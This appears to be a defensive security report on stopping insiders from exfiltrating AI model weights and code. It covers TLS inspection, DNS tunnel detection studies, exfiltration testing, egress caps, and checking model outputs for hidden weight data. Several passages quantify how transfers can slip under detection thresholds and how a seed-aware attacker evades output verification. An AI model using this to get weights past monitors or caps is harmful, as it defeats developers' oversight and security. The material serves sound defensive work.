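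In the European Union, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must keep it proportionate to the purpose, and must tell staff about it. If the risk to staff is high, the employer must normally assess the privacy effects beforehand. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data-protection authorities, advised employers that use TLS inspection to avoid intercepting private webmail and visits to banking and health sites. Its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* also suggested offering staff an unmonitored connection, such as separate Wi-Fi for personal devices.

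The opinion also favours keeping no permanent log of employees' activity, or logging only when the system detects an incident. This conflicts with investigations like Google's, which relied on old records that no alert had flagged. A company can reduce this conflict by recording only the account, destination, size and time of uploads to sites that accept files, and by restricting who can search those records. It should write down why it needs to keep them for two years and have a lawyer in each country review the reasons, since some countries also require consultation with employee representatives.

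Blocking private webmail is often better for both the company and its employees than reading it. Blocking closes an obvious route for stolen files, and employees can still use their phones for personal messages.

### When inspection is worth it

NIST accepts that a company may weigh the risk of a vulnerable inspection device against the harm of losing its view of the traffic. That comparison will come out differently for each destination and group of machines. A company should decrypt a connection only if it meets all of these conditions:

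- Staff need the destination for work, and people can also upload to accounts there that the company doesn't control.
- A mirror, a private link or a setting on the provider's side can't give enough protection.
- The decrypted content or account name would lead the company to block the upload or call the employee by the next working day.
- The proxy passes the certificate tests, keeps its signing key in hardware, and has a team that can patch or disconnect it within days.

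The machines that hold weights fail the first condition because they have no outside destinations. Most connections from the research cluster fail the second, since mirrors and private links can replace them. A shared code host or storage service that the cluster can't do without may still justify inspection.

Inspection is most justified on laptops, because staff use them to reach code hosts, cloud storage and AI assistants that also serve personal accounts. The developer can inspect those services, block the file-sharing sites it doesn't need, and leave banking and health sites encrypted. For ordinary reading, staff can use a remote browser that blocks uploads, so the developer doesn't have to decrypt thousands of sites.

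A company that meets every other condition but cannot yet run the proxy safely should wait to inspect TLS traffic. In the meantime, it can block the riskiest sites and use security software on its laptops to inspect files before they leave.

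## Measuring what still gets out: encrypted files, tunnels and slow transfers

A company with a strict allowlist, a locked resolver and a well-run inspection proxy can still lose data through the traffic it permits. An insider can encrypt a file before uploading it, carry data inside another kind of traffic (a tunnel), or send too little at a time to trigger an alert (a slow transfer). Some of these routes can carry terabytes and others only a few kilobytes a day, so a defender needs to know each route's capacity to work out which secrets could leak through it.

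### Why no filter stops everything

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks the program's access to files and messages, it could encode data in the bill that the owner must receive for the work. It could also vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called routes like system load, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

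Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical. He argued that a trustworthy system could block each channel in turn, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them. Restricting the form of the bill might reduce the leak through it to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much more work. His easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much each covert channel can carry.

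An employee on a company network has the same opportunities as Lampson's program, because every permitted connection involves a choice of site, time and size. Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, give the example of a machine that makes one DNS lookup a day and chooses between two ordinary names. Each choice conveys one bit, and no analyst could reasonably recognise it as theft. A company can tolerate a leak that slow, because a 50-megabyte archive would take about 1.1 million years to send.

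### Files that inspection can't read

Encrypting a file does not limit how much an insider can send. If the engineer encrypts the source code archive and uploads it to a permitted site, all 50 megabytes can leave in seconds. The inspection proxy removes the TLS encryption, but the company has no key for the file's own encryption, so searches for labels, known passages or planted markers find nothing.

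The proxy can still record the account, the time and the size, which encryption barely changes. It can also record that it failed to open the file. Software can often recognise a password-protected archive from its header. For other files, it can measure entropy, or how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i, and H ranges from 0 to 8 bits per byte. Source code usually scores around 4 or 5 because a few characters dominate. An encrypted file scores almost 8, but so do many photos, videos and ordinary compressed archives, so alerting on entropy alone would cause constant false alarms.

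A better rule considers both whether the software can read a file and where the file is going. Suppose staff make a million uploads a day and the software can't open 2,000 of the files. Most of those are backups and encrypted documents going to known partners, but 40 are going to personal accounts. At five minutes each, a reviewer could check those 40 in under three and a half hours. The company could also block them automatically, since few employees have a business reason to send an unreadable file to a personal account.

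Software on the laptop may record better evidence. It can log that a program read several thousand source files and wrote one unreadable file a few minutes before the upload.

Converting a file can also defeat inspection, as Ding's exported notes apparently did at Google, but some conversions make the data much larger. Suppose the engineer's archive unpacks to 200 megabytes of text, and each 150-kilobyte screenshot shows 3 kilobytes of it. Capturing the whole repository would take about 67,000 screenshots, or 10 gigabytes, but capturing a few important pages would take less than a megabyte.

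Steganography, which hides data inside a picture or recording, also increases the amount of data to send. If hidden data could make up a tenth of each photo, the 50-megabyte archive would need 500 megabytes of photos, and a terabyte of weights would need 10 terabytes. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists monitoring for steganography among the ways to prevent data theft. For large secrets, though, the number of photos going to one account may be easier to notice than the data hidden in any single photo.

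### Tunnels inside permitted protocols

A tunnel inside HTTPS can carry data almost as fast as the network connection allows. It needs a cooperating machine at the other end, so a good allowlist blocks most such tunnels. The rest may leave a pattern in the connection records, such as a session that lasts all night or sends far more than it receives. NIST also recommends monitoring for beaconing, in which a machine contacts the same destination at regular intervals.

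Another NIST control requires systems to enforce protocol formats. A firewall that parses each message can reject a remote-login session on a port meant for web traffic, but not stolen code pasted into a correctly formatted bug report.

Researchers have measured DNS tunnels in unusual detail. Most networks permit DNS lookups, even from machines that can't otherwise reach the internet. When a machine looks up a name, the resolver may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner, who can read the full name. A name can be up to 255 bytes long, and part of it can be stolen data.

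In tests, DNS tunnels have carried up to 110 kilobytes a second, enough to send the engineer's archive in about eight minutes. They can generate up to 2,000% more traffic, which makes them conspicuous on a monitored network. A resolver that answers only internal names blocks these tunnels in the research cluster, but laptops usually need outside lookups, so the company has to monitor their DNS traffic.

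### What researchers have measured in DNS

#### Limiting the information in lookups

Obvious warning signs of a DNS tunnel, such as very long domain names, are also common in legitimate traffic. Paxson and colleagues found 76,523 lookups with names of at least 100 bytes in one day at a US national laboratory. Antivirus, backup and music programs produce names that look like gibberish.

The team therefore measured how much information the lookups could contain, whatever they looked like:

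1. The software groups each day's lookups by the machine that sent them and the registered domain they were for.
2. For each group, it lists the names, the types of record requested and the time between lookups, since an insider could encode data in any of these.
3. It compresses each list in several ways and keeps the smallest result. The compression is reversible, so the result is an upper limit on the information in the list. A name repeated a thousand times shrinks to almost nothing, while a thousand random names barely shrink.
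4. It adds up the three sizes. If the total exceeds 4 kilobytes, it flags the domain for an analyst, unless one has already cleared that domain.

To check the estimates, the researchers sent a compressed 99,438-byte file through a tunnel, and the software overestimated its size by 11%. With three other encodings, the estimates were 5% to 11% too high.

They then applied the method to 230 billion real lookups. Three of the networks, at an industrial research laboratory, the national laboratory and a supercomputer centre, kept separate records for each machine. Over three to seven years of logs, the method flagged 833 domains on these networks:

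| What the analysts found | Domains |
|---|---|
| Harmless use | 621 |
| Misconfigured software | 116 |
| Lookups that turn addresses into names | 49 |
| Unexplained | 41 |
| Malware | 4 |
| Confirmed tunnels | 2 |

Both tunnels belonged to staff at the national laboratory, who said they had set them up to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots. The method found another 57 tunnels in traffic pooled from many organisations. At least 52 of those came from products for evading censorship or Wi-Fi charges.

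Although almost every alert was false, the workload was small. After the first week, the busiest of the three networks typically produced alerts for two new domains a week. A simpler detector that added up the lengths of all the names, with the same 4-kilobyte limit, produced 200 times as many alerts.

Lowering the limit creates more work for analysts. At the research laboratory, reducing it from 4,096 bytes to 256 would have increased their workload about 50-fold, to perhaps 100 domains a week. An analyst can also clear a domain by mistake if an insider makes the lookups resemble those of a legitimate service.

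#### Detecting low-rate transfers

*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) describes a method meant to detect malware that sends less data than an ordinary tunnel. The method groups lookups by domain and every hour reviews the last six hours of traffic. It scores each domain on features such as how long the names are, how random their characters are and how rarely the names repeat. A model trained on normal traffic then picks out the most unusual domains, and the resolver blocks them.

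The researchers used a week of traffic from Akamai, a company that delivers web content, with an average of 35 million lookups an hour. They trained the model on the first day and tested it on the other six. They added traffic from two tunnelling programs and from simulations of two pieces of malware, one of which was used to steal 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot in 2014.

The model detected both tunnelling programs and both pieces of malware when its threshold was set to flag about one normal domain in 50,000. It wrongly flagged 18 domains in six days, mostly belonging to security services that use DNS to check addresses or files. After two days, it produced at most one new false alarm a day. Two earlier methods caught the tunnelling programs but missed the malware.

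An insider could send data far more slowly than this malware. The Home Depot simulation made about three lookups a second, each containing a card number, so it sent tens of bytes a second. To save computing time, the method ignores any domain that receives fewer than ten different names in six hours. At 255 bytes per name, an insider could send about 2.5 kilobytes to a domain every six hours without the model examining it.

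#### Stopping a tunnel while it runs

A fast tunnel can carry stolen data out before a daily or hourly check runs. At 110 kilobytes a second, it could send 396 megabytes in an hour, nearly eight times the size of the engineer's archive.

*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes a method that runs on the DNS resolver. It keeps a running estimate of how much new information each domain has received, and blocks further lookups to that domain once the estimate exceeds a limit. It uses a constant amount of memory and can process more than 600,000 lookups a second.

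In tests on more than 250 billion real DNS lookups, the resolver-based method detected transfers as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, with a false-alert rate below 0.4%. That is about 60 kilobytes a day, 15 times the limit Paxson and colleagues used. A company could run both methods, stopping fast tunnels at the resolver and finding slower ones in a daily review.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić trained a small language model to recognise stolen data in individual domain names (*Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining*, 2026). They used a day of DNS lookups from a Serbian internet provider and added artificial thefts. At a setting meant to misclassify no more than 0.1% of normal names, the best version caught 99.3% of the 3,265 malicious names, missing about 24.

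Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can be too high. The national laboratory's machines looked up 1.2 million different names on the day Paxson and colleagues examined, so at this rate the model would wrongly flag about 1,200 of them. Grouping the flagged names by domain would reduce the number of alarms, but the model would work better as one piece of evidence than as an alarm by itself.

A company should also train such a model on its own DNS lookups, because a version first trained on names from a different source did worse than one without that earlier training. The thefts were simulated with known programs, so the result may not apply to an insider who writes a new one. *From Graphs to Gates* (2025) lists unfamiliar tunnelling tools and real-time use among the unsolved problems in DNS tunnel research.

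### How long a theft would take

Dividing the size of a secret by the rate that can escape detection gives the time a theft would take. Under the 4-kilobyte limit, one machine can send at most 4,096 bytes a day to one domain without an alert:

- 50 megabytes of code: 50,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 12,200 days, or 33 years.
- 1 terabyte of weights: 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 244 million days, or 668,000 years.

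The table compares this with the other rates.

| Rate of transfer through DNS | Data per day | 50 MB of code | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tunnel that nobody monitors | 9.5 GB | 8 minutes | 105 days |
| Slowest rate Ozery and colleagues detected | 60 kB | 2.3 years | 45,000 years |
| Rate below which Nadler and colleagues don't check | 10 kB | 13 years | 268,000 years |
| Limit used by Paxson and colleagues | 4 kB | 33 years | 668,000 years |

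These times assume one machine and one domain. Paxson and colleagues acknowledge that an insider could spread the data over several domains. With 100 domains, the code would take about four months, while the weights would still take almost 6,700 years. To catch this, the researchers suggest totaling the information in all of a machine's outside lookups, excluding those to well-known services.

None of these limits protects a very small secret. Four kilobytes is about two pages of text, enough to describe the main settings of a training run.

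### Slow transfers in ordinary uploads

An insider can also send data slowly through ordinary web uploads, which can carry much more than DNS. A threshold that resets every day does not count uploads from earlier days. If the company investigates anyone who sends more than 50 megabytes in a day, the engineer can send 2 megabytes a day and finish the archive in 25 working days without triggering an alert.

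Adding up the uploads over several months makes such a transfer easier to detect. Suppose the engineer normally sends 20 megabytes a day to a permitted storage site, with a standard deviation of 10 megabytes. The standard deviation measures how much the amount usually varies from day to day. The theft adds 2 megabytes a day, so after n days the extra data comes to 2n megabytes. If the daily variations are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only as 10√n. The theft therefore stands out more as time passes:

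| Working days | Extra data sent | Standard deviation of the total | Extra ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 MB | 10 MB | 0.2 |
| 25 | 50 MB | 50 MB | 1 |
| 100 | 200 MB | 100 MB | 2 |
| 225 | 450 MB | 150 MB | 3 |

An alert at three standard deviations would go off after 225 working days, or nearly a year. In a company of 1,000 people, chance alone would set off one or two alerts at each review. Real work is less regular than this. A new project can double someone's uploads, so detection would probably take longer or produce more false alarms.

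That is too late for source code, because the archive was gone after 25 days. The same calculation is reassuring for weights, because the engineer would have to send an extra 4.4 gigabytes a day to move a terabyte in 225 working days, and that would stand out on the first day.

The company can detect code theft much sooner if it totals the data each person sends to each receiving account, though this usually requires TLS inspection. Most employees should send little or nothing from a work laptop to a personal storage account. If the company sets an alert to investigate anyone who sends more than 20 megabytes to one personal account within a year, the engineer triggers it on the eleventh working day, when 22 of the 50 megabytes have left. At the estimated average of 4 megabytes a day, Ding's uploads would have triggered it within a week.

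An insider who knows this rule could divide the archive among five accounts and send only 10 megabytes to each. The company therefore also needs to total what each person sends to all outside accounts. That total would still pass 20 megabytes on the eleventh day.

### Testing with harmless marked files

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to run exfiltration tests, in which someone tries to get data out. The previous version required only prevention, according to Cloudaware's *SC-7 (10) PREVENT UNAUTHORIZED EXFILTRATION*. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists the control in the strictest set of requirements for cloud services used by the US government, and lets each organisation decide how often to test.

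*Prevent Exfiltration*, guidance for AI developers from the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, recommends tracking outbound volume and profiling traffic, with a hard limit in case detection fails. A company can test whether these measures work on its own network.

#### Preparing the test

A senior manager first approves the test in writing, and the approval names the dates, the accounts involved and the person who can stop it. The testers use ordinary staff accounts, since an administrator's account may have exemptions. The staff who review alerts should not know the dates, but one of their managers should, so that nobody calls the police or suspends the tester.

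The testers create files that contain no company secrets:

- An imitation source repository, with invented code and a unique marker in every file.
- An encrypted copy and a converted copy of that repository.
- An imitation weights file filled with random numbers and labelled with a marker.

Each attempt needs its own marker so investigators can tell which route a file took. The testers add the readable markers and passages to the list of secrets the inspection software looks for. They send everything to accounts and servers the company controls, where they can count what arrived.

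#### Running it from each zone

The table shows a basic set of attempts for the AI developer with three zones.

| Starting point | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop in the office | Upload readable code to a test account that resembles a personal one | Inspection blocks it |
| Laptop in a hotel | Upload the encrypted copy to the same account | The proxy blocks it, or someone calls by the next working day |
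| Laptop in the office | Upload 2 MB a day for five weeks | The long-term total raises an alert |
| Research cluster | Look up marked names under a test domain | The resolver refuses and logs the machine |
| Research cluster | Upload to another storage area at a permitted provider | The proxy refuses |
| Machines holding weights | Copy the imitation weights to the research cluster, a laptop and outside | The first copy fails |

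For the lookup test, a specialist should generate a known amount of marked traffic. The testers can then compare the detector's estimate with that amount, as Paxson and colleagues did.

For each attempt, the testers record:

- The starting point, account, destination, marker, size and start time.
- How many bytes arrived, according to the receiving server.
- Which control blocked or logged the attempt, and whether the log identified the right person.
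- How long it took for an alert to go off and for someone to call the tester.

Testers should also send a few harmless files that the rules permit, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every theft test but leave staff unable to work.

#### How often to repeat it

A small automated test from each zone can run every week, since it takes little effort and quickly reveals a broken rule or a proxy that has stopped logging. The full set should run every three months and after any major change, such as a new proxy version, storage provider or AI coding tool. The five-week upload can run several times a year at varying speeds to find the slowest transfer the company can detect.

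#### Reading the results

A failed test can have several causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrived and no log recorded it | The route bypasses the company's exit | Close the route and look for other evidence of its use |
| A log recorded it but no alert went off | The rule or threshold is wrong | Correct it and run it on the past two years of logs |
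| An alert went off but nobody acted | Reviewers have too many false alarms or too little time | Reduce the alarms or add staff |
| A control blocked it but left no log | Logging is broken | Repair it, since investigators would miss a real attempt |
| The attempt failed because of an outage or an expired certificate | The test didn't reach the control | Run it again |

If a tester can upload code unnoticed, an employee may already have done the same, so searching the old logs is as important as fixing the rule.

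Some attempts will partly succeed. Suppose the proxy stops a 500-gigabyte imitation weights file after 3 gigabytes have left the network. A thief could do little with that fraction of a model, so the control may be adequate for protecting weights. But 3 gigabytes could hold 60 copies of the engineer's archive, so a control that reacts only at that point would not protect source code.

A run of successful blocks can also create too much confidence. If a control misses a fraction p of attempts at random, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of blocking n attempts in a row. Blocking 20 attempts out of 20 is therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 blocks without a miss. Even then, the result covers only the routes that the testers tried, and an insider could choose another. At least one tester in each full round should be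 an engineer from the zone under test who is allowed to look for routes that aren't on the list.

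## Capping outbound volume to protect model weights

An egress cap, the last of the four network controls, limits how much data may leave in a given time. A two-page research note passes under any workable limit, but a one-terabyte file needs either a fast connection or a lot of time.

### Why size helps the defender

An insider can defeat content inspection by encrypting a file, and a domain allowlist by sending the file to a permitted site. Neither method makes the file smaller, so neither helps against a cap on outbound volume. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Lampson proposed the same kind of limit for covert channels.

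Because a cap doesn't require decryption, it also avoids the security risks and broken tools that come with TLS inspection.

The best place for a cap is around the machines that hold weights, not at the company's internet exit. In the three-zone network described earlier, those machines have no route to the internet, but they send answers to a gateway and may send logs to a monitoring system. An insider could copy the weights to the research cluster, then to a laptop, and then to a removable drive. None of those copies would cross the internet exit, but a cap around the weight machines would slow the first one. Neither cap would stop someone from plugging a drive straight into one of the machines, so the company also needs physical controls there.

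The cap has to cover all outbound traffic, including logs, backups and DNS lookups. If the company limits customer traffic to 1 megabit per second but leaves a 10-gigabit backup link uncapped, a thief can send the weights over the backup link.

### How long a capped theft takes

The time a theft takes depends on three numbers:

transfer time = size ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. Network speeds are in bits, and a byte is eight bits. With a cap of 1 megabit per second and no compression:

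- 1 terabyte of weights: 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.
- 5 gigabytes of source code: 40,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

A longer transfer gives the company more chances to notice the theft. If the chance of detection on any one day is p, the chance of catching the thief within T days is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, the company has about a 61% chance of catching the thief before all the weights are gone.

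Compressing the weights before sending them removes much of the protection a volume cap provides. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a small model of 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold with little loss of accuracy. If the same factor holds for a large model, a cap that seems to give the company months to detect a theft may give it only days.

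| What leaves at 1 megabit per second | Transfer time | Chance of detection at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GB of source code | 11 hours | 0.5% |
| 1 TB of weights, compressed 16-fold | 5.8 days | 6% |
| 1 TB of weights, uncompressed | 93 days | 61% |

The 16-fold figure is relative to an original with two bytes per weight. If the terabyte in the example already used half a byte per weight, the thief could expect to shrink it only about four-fold, and the transfer would take 23 days. A planner should therefore start from the number of weights rather than the file size.

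The 1% figure is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the daily chance of detection were 10%, the company would have a 46% chance of catching even the compressed transfer. The formula also assumes that each day's chance is independent, which may be too optimistic. If nobody collects logs from the channel the thief is using, the company will probably miss the theft on day 90 for the same reason it missed it on day 1.

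### Choosing the limit

A company can turn the formula around and start from the delay it wants:

permitted rate = size ÷ (compression factor × transfer time)

Suppose a company wants stealing a terabyte of weights to take at least a year, even if the thief compresses them 16-fold. The compressed file is 62.5 gigabytes, so the company has to cap outbound traffic at about 171 megabytes a day, or 16 kilobits per second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem.

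A daily cap of 171 megabytes may still be enough for some work. At six bytes per word, it allows about 28 million words, far more than a research team could read in a day. But it would serve only about 5,700 customers a day if each received 5,000 words, too few for a popular public service.

The cap's time period matters too. A rate of 1 megabit per second adds up to 10.8 gigabytes a day. If the company enforces only the daily total, someone can send a 5-gigabyte repository in seconds and stay within the limit, whereas the same transfer would take 11 hours if the company enforced the rate. A terabyte of weights would take 93 days under either limit.

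Because a cap forces anyone stealing weights to transfer them slowly, the company should also keep a running total of unexplained outbound traffic for as long as the model is worth stealing. It can account for most outbound data by matching it to customer requests, scheduled backups and known logs. If the compressed weights would fill 62.5 gigabytes, staff should investigate the unexplained traffic long before the total reaches that size.

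### Anthropic's controls and the insiders they leave out

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The egress limit was one of more than 100 security controls, many of which followed established practice, but Anthropic described this one as more experimental.

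The company did not give a figure for the limit, but it expected to lower the limit over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before detection, even after compromising much of the company's other security. In 2025, then, the controls helped with detection but did not guarantee that the weights would stay inside.

Later accounts are similarly cautious. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the controls made the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", and it used the same words that April in a report on Claude Mythos Preview. Egress limits were still among the ten controls for protecting weights listed in the company's August risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress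 limits have a known weakness.

Anthropic's security commitments come from its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised repeatedly. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the security standard that now covers its strongest models. That day, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described the change as minor.

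The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access to the systems that process weights, not on skill. An ordinary engineer who maintains those systems would qualify.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The new version still left sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope. According to Anthropic's risk report that month, defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". rud.is reports that both groups were still excluded in August.

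An egress cap limits these insiders too, because it applies to everyone's traffic. But they are the people most likely to know which network links it doesn't cover, and some of them may be able to change the cap.

Anthropic has also been considering stronger isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow down work, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

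### A limit built into hardware

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It calls for a hardware-enforced limit on the bandwidth leaving each isolated enclave that holds weights. The limit should be low enough to prevent theft of the weights even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the attempt.

A cap on outbound volume removes the need to guess a daily chance of detection. At 16 kilobits per second, a thief would need a year to send the compressed terabyte, even if no one was watching. The model might be out of date by then, but a company that expects its weights to stay valuable for longer would need a lower limit.

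The draft doesn't set one limit for every company, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If they aren't, the company has to find other controls.

The draft suggests several ways to reduce the outbound traffic:

- Put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave.
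- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.
- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only the totals.
- Have the most capable model write high-level plans for experiments, and let weaker models outside carry them out.

These methods suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the draft covers. The draft is meant to help companies prepare facilities that could meet the standard by 2028 or 2029.

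### Serving customers

A cap is much harder to set on machines that answer the public. Suppose 100 million people use a text service each day and each receives 5,000 words. At six bytes per word, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day, while the model that produces the text might take up only one.

Suppose also that 2,000 groups of machines share the work, and each group holds a full copy of the weights. An average group sends 1.5 gigabytes a day. If the company caps each group at twice that amount, a thief who controls one group has 1.5 gigabytes a day to spare and needs 667 days to send the weights, or 42 days with 16-fold compression. A thief who controls all 2,000 groups can send a small piece from each and finish in eight hours, or half an hour with compression.

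A second cap on the combined traffic helps only a little. If the company sets it 5% above the normal total, the thief can still send 150 gigabytes a day, enough to get the compressed weights out in ten hours. The company can't set the cap much lower without cutting off customers on a busy day.

Egress filtering can still restrict how a thief uses the spare capacity under a volume cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking the answers a server sends against the model's expected output, since hidden data would change the text. It also recommends allowing a message out only if it matches an incoming request. A thief then can't open a connection and send the file, but has to pose as a customer and hide pieces of it in ordinary answers.

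#### What output checking can detect

The check runs the same request again on a trusted machine and compares the two answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually chooses each one partly at random. The trusted machine repeats those choices by using the same seed, the number that determines them.

Honest answers can still differ, because small rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token the model selects. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four openly available models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers. An alarm that went off at every mismatch would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

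The method therefore takes into account how easily rounding could explain each mismatch, and adds up the evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, provided that the requests and machines resemble those used to set it up. A new kind of customer or a software update may require setting it up again.

The researchers simulated attackers with and without knowledge of the seed. The method detected the attacker who didn't know the seed in every run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could confine the changes to places where an honest mismatch was likely. On one model, the method never detected this attacker within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. An insider who runs the servers might well have access to the seed.

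Stealing weights at that rate would still be very slow. Assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the service in the example sends about 670 billion tokens a day, which could hide 2.5 gigabytes. Sending the compressed weights would take 25 days, even if the thief received every answer the service sent. A thief with 1% of the accounts would need almost seven years.

A cap on outbound volume doesn't stop small secrets from leaking. A 4-kilobyte description of a training method would fit into the answers that about 160 customers receive in a day. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that their method doesn't stop such leaks, though it may slow the theft of weights enough to matter.

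Anthropic, where one of the three authors works, has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a particular set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the project was meant to reveal whether attackers had modified a model after training. A check designed for that purpose might miss data hidden in the outputs of an unmodified model.

#### Making room for a tighter cap

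*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing legitimate text before it leaves the network, so that a company can set a tighter cap without cutting customers off. If the service in the example could compress its text to a tenth of its size, its 3 terabytes a day would become 300 gigabytes. A gateway outside the boundary would decompress the text before passing it on. The compression wouldn't help the thief, who would already have compressed the weights as far as possible.

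Images, sound and video use far more of the allowance than text does. One minute of video might take up 10 megabytes, as much as 1.7 million words of text. A company that offers both text and video should run the video model on separate machines, so that its large outputs don't require a higher cap on the machines that hold the more valuable text model.

### Copies between sites

AI companies have good reasons to send complete sets of weights out of a building. A new model has to reach every data centre that will serve it, and a training run spread over several sites exchanges data throughout. Copying a terabyte of weights to another site within a day requires a link of about 93 megabits per second. If the cap always allows that rate, a thief can also copy the weights out in a day.

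The cap also slows legitimate transfers of checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. At 1 megabit per second, one 10-terabyte checkpoint would take two and a half years to transfer. The simplest solution is to store checkpoints inside the same boundary as the training machines, where the cap doesn't apply. A fire or flood could then destroy every copy, so the company still has to move some elsewhere.

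An organization could build a dedicated link between two protected sites and exempt that link from the cap. The equipment at each end should accept connections only from the other site and encrypt all traffic between them. The exemption is safe only if an insider can't redirect the link or copy the data out through a weaker cap at the far end, so both sites need the same cap.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that companies can secure long-distance links against state attackers, even with several encryption devices in a row, so their draft calls for staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. They speculate, for example, that some forms of training might work if sites exchanged updates by drive once a day.

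Drives create a new opportunity for theft, since one that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. The company can reduce the risk by sending the decryption key separately and having two people accompany the drive. This is practical for an occasional new model but much less practical for hourly checkpoints.

### People who can raise the limit

A cap on outbound traffic protects model weights only if the process for changing it is also secure. Suppose answers to customers start backing up one night, and the engineer on call raises the limit from 1 megabit to 10 gigabits per second for an hour. A terabyte of weights could leave in just over 13 minutes. An insider who knows how the company handles outages might deliberately cause one so that someone raises the limit.

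A second person's approval may not help much if that person is tired and under pressure to restore the service. The company can limit the damage by approving an amount of data instead of a higher speed. If the engineer asks for an extra 5 gigabytes, the approver can compare that with the size of the backlog, and the allowance runs out even if everyone forgets about it. Five gigabytes is only 8% of the compressed weights in the example, but 13 such allowances would be enough for the whole file, so the log should show their total.

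If the link physically can't run faster than the limit, the easiest way to cheat is gone, because an administrator can't raise the limit with a password and has to go to the equipment. Someone could still run a second cable around the device that enforces the limit, so the company needs locked racks and regular inspections. It can also have different teams count the data on each side of the boundary. If more data arrives outside than the device recorded going out, some of it left by another route.

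A tester can check the limit by sending random data across the boundary as fast as possible. If the limit is 1 megabit per second, no more than 450 megabytes should arrive in an hour. The tester should repeat this from several machines at once, because the company may have mistakenly set the limit for each machine instead of for the whole group.

### Why caps do little for code and ideas

A cap strict enough to protect weights barely delays the theft of source code. At 1 megabit per second, the engineer's 50-megabyte archive uploads in less than seven minutes. Delaying it for the 93 days that the uncompressed terabyte would take requires a cap of 50 bits per second, or about six characters a second, and nobody could run a research cluster or use a laptop at that speed.

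Stopping a theft of code partway achieves less than stopping a theft of weights partway, because a few files may be all the thief needs. Code is also stored on machines that many people use for ordinary work, where legitimate traffic is heavier and less predictable than on the machines that hold weights.

Capping outbound volume leaves a serious gap, because a rival with enough computing power could use stolen code and research to train a comparable model without taking the weights. The draft SL5 standard counts this code and research, as well as the weights, among the assets to protect. It places the code and research in the wider research network, which has no outside connections, and calls for background checks and monitoring of the people who work there.

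Research ideas are the hardest to protect by capping outbound volume, because an engineer can remember them and take them to a new employer without sending anything over the network.
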